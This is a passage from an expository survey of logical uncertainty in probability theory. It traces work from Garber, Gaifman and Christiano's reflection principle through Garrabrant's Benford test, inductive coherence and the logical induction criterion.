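| false | true | true | 0 | 0.06 | possible |
| false | true | false | 0 | 0.14 | ruled out |
| false | false | true | 0 | 0.09 | ruled out |
| false | false | false | 0.50 | 0.21 | possible |

If they drop the impossible worlds and rescale the rest, Ruth assigns 0.375 to all three sentences, while Tom assigns about 0.36 to A, 0.29 to B and 0.5 to C. Someone with opinions only about A, B and C may have no weights for the eight worlds. Pettigrew points out that two standard defences of Bayesian updating then fail, because both need those weights to calculate the expected value of an updating plan. A betting argument by David Lewis and an accuracy argument by Ray Briggs and Pettigrew still apply.

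### Excuses for not thinking

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that a norm of this kind requires nothing, since for any sentence there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that no sentence is compulsory for everybody. For example, he has taught logic many times and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If a mental slip led him to give this implication a probability of 0.5, he would violate the norm.

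The reply is sound, but a person who never bothers to think still satisfies the rule. To criticise her, Pettigrew uses a theorem Good published in 1967. It implies that a person facing a decision never expects to do worse by first collecting free information. If the prize for naming Savage's digit is a dollar, a guess is worth 10 cents on average and knowing the digit is worth a dollar. She should compute it if that costs less than 90 cents and guess otherwise. An ideal agent loses nothing by thinking, so Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient. This partly answers Savage. But working out whether to think also takes thought, and a person who first worked out whether each such calculation was worthwhile would never start.

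The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe what goes wrong in such cases. A chess player who overlooks that her move allows an easy checkmate does not seem to believe in a situation where the move is safe. It is hard to say what that situation would be, for example whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move. Schwarz thinks she has the information but fails to access it. His objection does not undermine Pettigrew's formal rule, which needs only truth values for the sentences in question, not a description of the worlds. But as an account of the player's mistake, the rule leaves out her failure to access the information, which Schwarz considers most important.

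### Implications as sentences

Ruth and Tom lacked a probability for the link itself. Daniel Garber supplied one in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), which addresses a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that his new equations gave the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for them. But the fact about Mercury already had probability 1, so conditioning on it could not raise the probability of Einstein's equations.

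Let H be Einstein's theory and E the fact about Mercury. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that H entails E. Ruling out the world in which H is true and E is false does not capture this discovery, because that world already had probability 0. Garber therefore added "H entails E" to the language as a further sentence, with its own probability. He treated it as atomic, with one special rule: "H, and H entails E, but not E" gets probability 0. Since E is certain, four combinations remain, which might have these weights:

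| H | H entails E | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.15 |
| true | false | 0.05 |
| false | true | 0.25 |
| false | false | 0.55 |

The probability of H rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, when Einstein learns that the entailment holds. But if the first two weights were swapped, it would fall from 0.20 to 0.05/0.30, about 0.17. Garber's rule permits both assignments, so it explains how the discovery could support the theory without showing that it had to.

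Ellery Eells raised a different problem in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990). Once physicists know that the theory entails the fact, the entailment is old evidence too. The fact and the entailment then both have probability 1, so conditioning on either changes nothing, yet physicists still cite Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. Garber's account describes how Einstein's confidence changed in 1915, not how well the evidence supports the theory today. It also doesn't help when a theorist designs a theory to yield a known fact and so knows about the entailment from the beginning.

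Pettigrew accepts Garber's extra sentences for cases like Einstein's, but shows that they cannot cover all logical learning. Someone might have a probability for the sentence "H entails E" without understanding it. To understand it, she must rule out the world where H and "H entails E" are true and E is false. Nothing she has an opinion about is false only in that world. She could add a sentence that describes that world, but she would first have to learn what the new sentence means, so at some point learning has to remove a world directly.

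Garber's reasoner must also recognise every tautology that can be checked with a truth table. A table for 20 atomic sentences has about a million rows, and one for 100 has about 10^30, so much of this requirement also has to be relaxed for a person with limited time.

### Coherence within a finite stock

Gaifman returned to the problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He restricted the reasoner to a finite set of sentences and required coherence only within it. Her probabilities must respect a logical relation if she can deduce it using only sentences in that set, but not if every proof requires a sentence outside it.

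Suppose that A implies B in one easy step and B implies C in another, but no short proof leads from A to C without B. If a reasoner's stock contains A and C but nothing about B, she may give A probability 0.5 and C probability 0.3. Once she adds B and the two easy steps to her stock, she must have P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C). No value of P(B) satisfies this, so she has to change P(A) or P(C).

Mersenne's false belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime fits this picture, because he had never considered the relevant product. At a meeting in 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole used ordinary long multiplication to show that 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1. Someone with those two factors and the steps of the multiplication in her stock would have to give Mersenne's claim probability 0.

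The stock changes with the problem at hand, so on this account a probability depends on the context as well as the person. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop a related idea. They represent one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each for a different kind of choice. As the person's attention shifts, successive sets of obvious logical facts become available to her, and she makes each choice by maximising expected utility under the assignment for that kind of choice. Schwarz finds such models more promising than impossible worlds because they can describe someone who has information but cannot access it when she needs it.

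### Christiano's tractable algorithm

None of these philosophers offered an algorithm. Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, tried to write one in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014). According to MIRI, which released the report, his algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates them on observations. MIRI also describes it as tractable, which in computer science usually means that the computation required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano saw the main technical difficulty as weakening the demand for consistency enough that a limited reasoner could meet it while still drawing useful conclusions and updating correctly.

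Updating can turn an undetected inconsistency into an obvious one. Suppose that a program checks its probabilities for only two sentences at a time. It has been told that no two of a, b and c can both be true, and it gives each of them probability 0.5. Every pair passes the check, because 0.5 + 0.5 is not above 1, but all three together add up to 1.5, which is impossible. Now the program updates on a being false. The probability of "b and not a" is 0.5, and so is that of "not a", so b gets probability 0.5/0.5 = 1. By the same calculation c also gets probability 1, although b and c exclude each other.

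Checking three sentences at a time catches this mistake but misses the same mistake in four mutually exclusive sentences with probability 1/3 each. Checking larger groups takes more computation. A thousand sentences form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and their complete truth table has 2^1000 rows, a 302-digit number. Any tractable method has to stop far short of the complete table, so it must accept some incoherence and try to keep it where it does little damage.

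Christiano also wanted to explain how physical observations can be evidence about mathematics. He treated a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains what people observe. Suppose, for example, that a machine tests whether numbers are prime and is right 99 times out of 100. A typical number N of about a hundred digits is prime with probability about 1/230. If the machine reports that N is prime, that probability rises to about 0.30 by Bayes' theorem. If a second machine, just as reliable and with independent errors, gives the same result, it rises to about 0.98.

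A reasoner who is coherent over PA is already certain whether N is prime, so for her the machines' reports are evidence only about whether the machines work. A reasoner with relaxed constraints can be unsure both whether N is prime and whether the machines work, and can use the reports to revise both probabilities.

### A reasoner's knowledge of her own probabilities

A year earlier Christiano had worked on how much a reasoner, even a coherent one, can know about her own probabilities. He brought the main idea to a MIRI workshop and wrote *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both at Google. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

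Tarski's theorem rests on sentences like "this sentence is not true", which have a counterpart in probability. If we add to arithmetic a symbol Pr(φ) for the probability a reasoner assigns to φ, Gödel's method yields a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "Pr(G) is below 0.5". If the reasoner always knew her probabilities exactly, no value of Pr(G) would be possible. If it were below 0.5, she would be certain that G is true and give it probability 1, and if it were 0.5 or more, she would be certain that G is false and give it probability 0.

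Christiano and his co-authors kept coherence and gave up exact self-knowledge. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

She therefore knows each of her probabilities to any stated precision, such as a millionth, but not always exactly. Under this principle P(G) still cannot be above or below 0.5, for the same reasons as before, but it can be exactly 0.5. She is then certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and gives probability 0.5 to Pr(G) being below 0.5, as the equivalence requires. The inequalities must be strict, because if the principle also held when a and b both equalled P(φ), she would be certain that Pr(G) is exactly 0.5, and G would get probability 0. Logical inductors handle such sentences similarly, with prices that approach the threshold.

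The proof that some assignment satisfies the reflection principle is nonconstructive. It starts from a theory that places no constraints on Pr, such as PA, and treats each coherent assignment as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of all the sentences. A coherent assignment is a report on P if it gives probability 1 to every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" that is true of P. An assignment satisfies the reflection principle if it is a report on itself.

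Three facts show that there is one:

- Every P has a report. Since the theory is silent about Pr, one can take a model of it and let Pr stand for the values of P.
- Any mixture of two reports on P is also a report on P, because it is certain of whatever both are certain of.
- Reports survive limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, and reports on them approach Q. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so are the values Pₙ(φ) from some point on. The reports from that point on are certain of "a < Pr(φ) < b", so Q is certain of it as well, and Q is a report on P.

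An extension of theorems by L. E. J. Brouwer and Shizuo Kakutani then applies. Brouwer had proved that any continuous movement of a disc's points within the disc leaves at least one point where it started. The extension covers infinitely many dimensions and allows each point to go to a set of points, provided that the sets have the properties given in the three facts. Some point must then belong to its own set, so some assignment is a report on itself.

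The reflection principle settles less about the opposite sentence, "my probability is above 0.5". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* investigates sentences of this type, which philosophers call truth-tellers. A probability strictly between 0.5 and 1 would make the reasoner certain of the sentence, and one strictly between 0 and 0.5 would make her certain it is false. The principle therefore allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, and by itself does not determine which.

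The principle also conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Consider the law that for every n above 0, Pr(G) is greater than 0.5 − 1/n. Each instance has probability 1, because P(G) is 0.5. But the law is equivalent to "Pr(G) is at least 0.5", which is the negation of G and so has probability 0.5. The reasoner therefore gives half its weight to models in which Pr(G) is below 0.5 by less than any ordinary fraction. These models contain numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

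She also cannot be sure that she obeys the principle. If she were certain that her own probabilities are coherent and satisfy it, she could go through the argument about G herself. She would conclude with certainty that Pr(G) is exactly 0.5 and hence that G is false, which would lower its probability to 0.

No program can compute the assignment, because it is coherent over arithmetic. Some assignments of this kind are limit-computable, since a program can keep searching for violations of coherence and the reflection principle, each of which would show up after finitely many steps, and discard the candidates that contain them. As in the earlier cases, this is little help to a limited reasoner. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that presented the paper for discussion, lists a computable version among the things still missing. It also notes that the result does not remove the "Löbian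 obstacle". Martin Löb's theorem implies that PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which makes it hard for a program to justify replacing itself with a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

### Before anyone has noticed

Garrabrant and colleagues observe that Hacking, Demski and Christiano all relax the rule that P(A) is at most P(B) whenever A implies B, applying it only once the reasoner has proved the implication. This leaves open which probabilities she should have before then, for example when she only suspects that A implies B.

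Garber's extra sentences allow a suspicion that A implies C to constrain Ruth's other probabilities. If she is 90 per cent sure of the implication, A can be true without C only in the remaining 10 per cent, so her probability for A should exceed her probability for C by at most 0.1. But Garber's rules don't require her to be 90 per cent sure. Before they noticed that C is "A or B", Ruth gave probability 0.8 to C and "A or B" having the same truth value, and Tom gave it 0.42. Hacking and Pettigrew would find no fault with either. Yet if the same pattern had held in a thousand similar cases, Ruth's number would have been much better, and Tom should have been able to see that without a proof. Christiano returned to such judgements years later in his work on heuristic estimates.

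## Predicting the next hard sentence: the Benford test and inductive coherence, 2015 to 2016

Saying that Tom should have learned from a thousand similar cases requires a standard for judging guesses made before a proof is found. The limit of a program's guesses for one sentence isn't enough, because a program can guess badly until it finds a proof and still have the right limit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction*, the first post in an online series by Scott Garrabrant, proposes asking harder questions as the program gets more time.

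For example, the nth question might be whether the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7, with n² steps allowed for the answer. A program could eventually compute any of these digits, but for large n it must answer long before it could finish. One can ask whether the probabilities it gives approach 0.1 as n grows. Earlier theories kept some logical omniscience because it makes a reasoner predictable enough to prove theorems about. Gaifman, for instance, required coherence within a finite set of sentences. Garrabrant's question allows theorems without assuming logical omniscience, because they concern long-run behavior over an infinite list of sentences.

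### First digits of enormous numbers

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, turned the idea into a concrete test. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. Powers of 3 provably follow it, because a power of 3 begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log10(2), and the fractional parts of the multiples of log10(3) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1.

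The test uses powers of 3 that grow extremely fast. The first is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Each later number is built by repeating the operation that produced the one before it. A program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the nth of these numbers begins with a 1" approaches log10(2) as n grows.

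The program must also run within a time limit. It receives each sentence as its number N in a list of all sentences, and the limit depends on a function T(N) chosen in advance, such as 2^N. T may grow much faster than 2^N, but the numbers in the test eventually outgrow it.

Nobody has proved that the first digits of these numbers follow Benford's law. When a commenter doubted that the digits look random, Garrabrant replied in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test* that anyone who disagrees can substitute another sequence they believe to be pseudorandom. A program can also pass the test by having the number 0.301 written into it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the right answer on every list of this kind, so they have to define which lists qualify.

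### Lists that look like coin tosses

The frequency of true sentences in a sequence is not always a good probability for each sentence. Half of the sentences "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even" and so on are true, but a quick check of the last digit gives a better answer than 0.5 for any of them. In an irreducible pattern, no quick check improves on the frequency.

Let S be an infinite list of sentences, each of which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) prove or refute, and suppose that a program can recognise members of S within time T(N). Let W be any program that picks out some members of S, also within time T(N), and let K(W) be its length in bits. Write r(m, W) for the share of provable sentences among the first m that W picks. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W picks,

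|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses keeps straying from its expected value. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns* explains that a bound that shrank any faster would exclude sequences produced by real coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses decided which sentences were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

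The factor K(W) allows for luck, because a long enough program can list a hundred true sentences and pick only those. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the bound for a program of 100 bits is 12.4 after a hundred sentences, which excludes nothing. The bound falls to 0.16 after a million sentences and to about 0.002 after ten billion.

### Why scoring whole programs fails

Garrabrant first tried a method modelled on Solomonoff's prior. It draws random programs, favouring short ones, until it finds one that has answered every earlier question correctly, then uses that program for the next question. He describes the method's failure in another post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*.

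Suppose that a and b are Benford sentences, b about a far larger number than a, and that t is the sentence "a and b are both true or both false". The programs must answer t before there is time to settle either a or b, so the right probability for t is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. By the time b comes up, the programs can compute a. Suppose a is true. Then t and b have the same truth value, so a program that answered t correctly will be right about b if it gives the same answer again. Repeating the answer means making one guess instead of two, so programs that copy their old answers survive more often.

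As a result, the method gives b a probability of about 0.58 when a is true and 0.42 when a is false. It should give 0.301 in both cases, since a has no bearing on b. Demski worked through the argument in the comments and thought it could become a proof, though neither he nor Garrabrant had written one. Garrabrant suspected that any method must fail if it draws programs according to their length and a score for how many answers they get right.

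### The algorithm

The algorithm that passes the test, called A_{L,T}, scores classes of sentences instead. L is a program that searches for proofs and refutations in ZFC. Given sentence number N, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. For each candidate P, it goes through all pairs of programs X and Y that are shorter than log N bits and accept sentence N within time T(N).
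3. For each pair, it goes through sentences 1 to N and picks out those that both programs accept in time. It runs L on each of these for time T(N), and stops at the first one that L does not settle.
4. It counts the settled sentences, Q, and the share of them that L proved, F. The score of X, Y and P is the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)).
5. For each P and Y, it finds the X with the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores over all Y as the verdict on P, and outputs the P with the lowest verdict.

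The published version, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), describes this as a search for a reference class. X picks out a class of similar sentences, and Y picks out a part of that class where the frequency is different. The score penalises X if its description is long, and gives less weight to that difference if Y's description is long. Stopping at the first unsettled sentence avoids biasing the count, because sentences with short proofs may be true more often than the rest.

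Suppose that X has 50 bits, Y has 20, and 30 per cent of the settled sentences are true. The scores for two candidates are then:

| Settled sentences | Score of P = 0.3 | Score of P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 million | 50 | 59 |
| 10 billion | 50 | 565 |

With little data, the length of X determines the score, and the wrong candidate scores as well as the right one. The wrong candidate can score as well with more data only if it uses a different X.

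The proof that the algorithm passes the Benford test is similar. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it. If P is within 1/N of p, choosing X = Z gives a low score whatever Y is, because the definition of an irreducible pattern limits how far F can be from p. The verdict on this P stays below some constant C however large N becomes.

Now take a P that differs from p by at least 0.01, and let Y = Z. Any X of C bits or more scores at least C, and only finitely many programs are shorter. Each shorter program that still accepts members of S late in the list selects a part of S in which the frequency approaches p, so |F − P| stays near 0.01 or above while √Q keeps growing. From some N onwards, all of these programs score above C too, and the algorithm rejects P. The same holds for any smaller margin, so the algorithm's answers on S converge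 to p.

### What passing the test costs

The running time is at most a constant times T(N) × N^4 × log T(N). The factor N^4 comes from about N candidates, N programs X, N programs Y and N sentences. A 50-bit program enters the search only when N exceeds 2^50, about 10^15, by which point N^4 exceeds 10^60. Garrabrant and colleagues do not present the algorithm as practical.

The theorem also gives no bound on how long the answers take to become good. In the original test, if T(N) is 2^N, no known method settles the third Benford sentence until N is a tower of trillions of threes. Until then, only two cases are settled, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither number begins with a 1. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, and it could be useful only for classes with many easy members.

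Repeatedly adding double negations to a sentence ψ gives an infinite list: ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. If ψ is provable, this list is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's answers along it approach 1. If ψ is refutable, they approach 0. If ψ is independent, Garrabrant and colleagues could not show that the answers converge at all, let alone to coherent values.

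*Optimal Predictor Schemes Pass a Benford Test* restates irreducible patterns in terms of complexity theory and proves that a different family of predictors passes the corresponding test.

### Respecting relations before the proof

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea of ever harder questions to logical relations. A program can be coherent in the limit and still ignore a logical relation until it finds a proof of it.

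Write P_n(φ) for a program's nth guess at the probability of φ. Call a list of sentences quickly computable if some program writes down its nth member within a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The guesses are inductively coherent if:

- P_n(0 = 1) approaches 0;
- P_n(φ_n) converges for every quickly computable list in which each sentence provably implies the next;
- P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) approaches 1 for any three quickly computable lists such that, for each n, the theory proves that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

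The definition pairs the nth guess with the nth sentence, whereas coherence in the limit keeps the sentence fixed while the guesses change. For example, a slow program given input n may return 0, return 1, or do neither. From some n onwards, the probabilities that the nth guess assigns to these three outcomes must add up to nearly 1, even if each run takes far longer than the time available.

Several other relations follow. If every φ_n is a theorem, then exactly one sentence in the triple φ_n, "0 = 1", "0 = 1" is true, so P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, even if the proofs grow faster than exponentially. If φ_n and ψ_n are provably equivalent, then the probabilities in the triple φ_n, "not φ_n", "0 = 1" and those in the triple ψ_n, "not φ_n", "0 = 1" both have sums that approach 1, so the probabilities of φ_n and ψ_n approach each other. Applying the conditions to lists that repeat one sentence forever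 shows that an inductively coherent program is coherent in the limit.

Garrabrant originally called the property uniform coherence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2* defines it for lists of sentences that any program writes down, at any speed. The definition compares the guessing program's tth guess with the latest sentence on the list at time t, so the guessing program has more time to respect a pattern that takes longer to write down. The post left open whether any guessing program could meet the conditions.

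### Drawing programs instead of sentences

A modified version of Demski's prior meets them. Demski's process draws single sentences, while the modified one feeds random bits to a universal computer and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with what the process has accepted so far, it adds every sentence on the list. Otherwise it discards them all.

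One draw can therefore bring in infinitely many theorems. Suppose that 20 bits specify a program that prints theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on. Each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of starting with those bits. The computable approximation makes 2^n draws at step n, so at step 23 it makes about 8.4 million, and the chance that none of them starts with those bits is about 0.0003.

A list of theorems cannot contradict a consistent list, so the approximation can reject it only if it has already accepted an inconsistent list without finding the contradiction. But the program that prints the theorems is almost certainly among some fixed number of early draws, and a long enough search finds the contradictions among those draws. From then on, φ_n is on the list at step n because a program printed it, even if the search has not had time to find a proof. The probability of φ_n therefore approaches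 1.

When exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true for each n, and a short program prints the theorems that say so, their probabilities add up to nearly 1 at a late step. For each of the three lists, other short programs print only its sentences or only their negations, and the approximation makes enough draws to find these programs and accept one of the two. Nearly every random theory therefore contains exactly one of the three sentences. When each sentence in a list implies the next, the sentences switch at most once in any completion, from false to true, so their probabilities converge. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant credits this result mainly to Benja Fallenstein.

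A single step of the approximation can require a great deal of computation. Step n averages over all ways of filling 2^n strings of 2^n bits each, so step 5, with 32 strings of 32 bits, already involves 2^1024 combinations. Inductive coherence limits how many steps a program needs before it respects a pattern, but not how long each step takes.

Inductive coherence also does not make a program learn frequencies. For the 10^n-th digit of π, it requires the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to nearly 1, but not to be equal. Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to arrive at 10 per cent for each digit.

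### When the answers come ever later

Machine learning has a standard way to learn frequencies, called online learning. A program predicts outcomes one at a time by combining the predictions of a set of forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. Usually the program learns each outcome before making its next prediction, but a program that uses small computations to predict the results of large ones has to wait longer and longer for those results. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows how these delays defeat the usual measure of success.

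That measure is regret, a program's total error minus the total error of the best forecaster. The usual goal is for the average regret per prediction to approach 0. But suppose the program must predict one coin toss once, the next toss ten times, the next a hundred times and so on, and learns each result only after making all its predictions of that toss. The coins are fair, so the best prediction is always 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time.

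A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. After six tosses there have been 111,111 predictions, 100,000 of them about the sixth. The optimal forecaster has a total error of about 27,778. The gambler's total is at most 11,111 if the sixth toss lands heads and at least 100,000 if it lands tails. Each new toss therefore outweighs all the earlier ones combined. If a second gambler always predicts tails, one of the two has a much lower total error than the optimal forecaster after every toss or nearly every toss. A program could keep its regret low only by leaning towards the correct side every time, which nobody can do with fair coins.

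Giving later predictions less weight does not solve the problem in general. Weights proportional to 1/n work against these gamblers, but they fail if the kth toss requires 10^(10^k) predictions.

An algorithm called EvOp (for "eventually optimal") solves this by counting only predictions whose outcomes can't all depend on the same toss. It compares two forecasters by finding a prediction on which they clearly disagree, waiting for its outcome, and only then looking for their next disagreement, so each toss counts at most once. Over a hundred tosses, the gambler's total error is about 50 and the optimal forecaster's is 25, and the gap keeps widening.

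EvOp compares every forecaster with every other in this way and copies the one whose worst comparison is best. Each comparison includes a small allowance in favour of the forecaster being examined, so a rival that has had more opportunities must show a larger lead. This stops a rival's lucky streak from disqualifying a good forecaster. Forecasters may abstain, so one can predict only digits of π.

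Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster makes the best possible predictions on a part of the sequence, and all the outcomes it predicts eventually arrive, then EvOp's errors on that part converge to that forecaster's. Convergence can be extremely slow. In the example, EvOp has to make more than 10^99 predictions to compare forecasters on a hundred tosses. The theorem also does not apply if the best available forecaster is good but not optimal.

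Moreover, the theorem applies to random outcomes, whereas computations are deterministic. A problem like the gamblers' could still arise with computations, for instance if larger and larger physics simulations contained more and more copies of one chaotic subsystem. Extending the theorem to computations would require defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every polynomial-time forecaster, and Garrabrant and colleagues knew of no satisfactory definition.

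### Two solutions that did not fit together

MIRI presented EvOp and inductive coherence as solutions to separate halves of the problem of logical uncertainty. EvOp can learn that 90 per cent of similar claims have been true. But if one claim is that a computation halts and outputs 1, and another is that it doesn't, nothing makes EvOp's probabilities for the two add up to 1. The modified Demski prior handles such pairs but may never learn the 90 per cent frequency. The methods used for each result did not seem to help with the other.

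In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions*, Garrabrant had already considered combining the Benford test with coherence in the limit. The two requirements are compatible. The test concerns only sentences that the theory proves or refutes, and for those, coherence in the limit requires only that the probabilities converge to 1 or 0. Its other requirements concern independent sentences. But a program can't use a separate method for each kind of sentence, because it can't determine which sentences are independent. Inductive coherence is even harder to combine with the test, because it also restricts the early guesses about provable sentences, which the test requires to match frequencies. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which gives a single algorithm that passes the test and is inductively coherent.

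## The logical induction criterion, 2016

Logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to make one algorithm learn both frequencies and logical relations, according to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result. The definition he wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor requires only that a program can compute the probabilities and that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. It has no explicit requirement to learn frequencies or logical relations. They derive ten more of the desiderata on their list from these two conditions. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, describes the setting as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures", in which new truths come out one by one.

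### A weaker Dutch book argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* illustrates the classical argument with someone who gives both S and "not S" a probability of 0.51. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if S is true, and 51 cents for one that pays a dollar if S is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly a dollar, so she loses 2 cents whatever happens.

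The bookmaker can do this without knowing anything about S. But with the 87,653rd digit of π, he profits only because he knows a theorem that the reasoner has not worked out. By the classical argument, she is irrational in both cases. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this "implausibly strong" and credit the point to Eells. Eells and Hacking had both wanted a weaker condition. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* addresses a similar question about programs: which Dutch book arguments apply to a fast computation that has to predict the results of a slow one.

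Under the new criterion, the bookmaker has to be an efficient program whose winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A bookmaker with one digit of π written into its program can buy a ticket on that digit every day for 10 cents and make 90 cents on each. But when a proof comes out, the reasoner can raise its price to a dollar, and the profits stop. The same happens with a thousand digits. To win without limit, the bookmaker has to keep finding badly priced sentences forever, and do so efficiently.

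The reasoner who prices S and "not S" at 51 cents each gets the same leeway. If she buys a pair of tickets at these prices every day for a week, she loses 14 cents but can still satisfy the criterion if her later prices are good. She fails the criterion if she keeps buying a pair at these prices every day forever.

### Prices and published theorems

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. P_n(φ), the price of φ on day n, is a fraction between 0 and 1 that serves as the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If P_n(φ) is 0.75, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents each that day. A share is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Traders can buy parts of a share. They can also sell shares they do not own, but then they owe a dollar per share if φ is true.

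Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Her beliefs on day n are whatever she has written in column n. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more time.

The deductive process is a sequence of finite lists of theorems, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each of which contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, D_n consists of the theorems of PA that have proofs of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

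A world has not been ruled out by day n if it makes every published theorem in D_n true and treats "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" correctly. For example, if it makes φ true and ψ false, it must make "φ or ψ" true and "φ and ψ" false. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a world propositionally consistent with D_n. It may still contradict PA in ways nobody has yet discovered.

### What a trader can do

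A trading strategy for day n lists finitely many sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy. A negative number means selling. The formulas can combine rational numbers and any prices up to and including day n by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1.

One strategy for day 5 buys P_5(not not φ) − P_5(φ) shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". Suppose φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 70. The strategy buys 0.2 shares of φ for 10 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 14 cents. Whatever φ means, the two sentences have the same truth value in every open world, so the shares cancel out and the trader keeps 4 cents. If φ is the more expensive of the two, the formula is negative, so the strategy sells φ and buys "not not φ".

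A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It runs in polynomial time if a program can write down the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This limit applies only to writing the strategy's formulas, not to computing the prices that appear in them, which may take far longer.

A trader's net worth is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value of its shares, and the value of the shares depends on the world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of its negation at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trades cost $2.47 in total and have the following results.

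| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | $0.53 |
| true | false | $1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", only the top two rows remain possible. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

### Exploitation

Write T_i for the cash and shares that a trader gets from its trades on day i, and W(T_1 + … + T_n) for the net worth of everything it holds after day n, according to world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of all the values

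W(T_1 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W still open on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, by constructing an algorithm, that every deductive process has one.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 100.

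| Day | Total spent | Net worth if "1 + 1 = 2" is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | $49.50 | −$49.50 |
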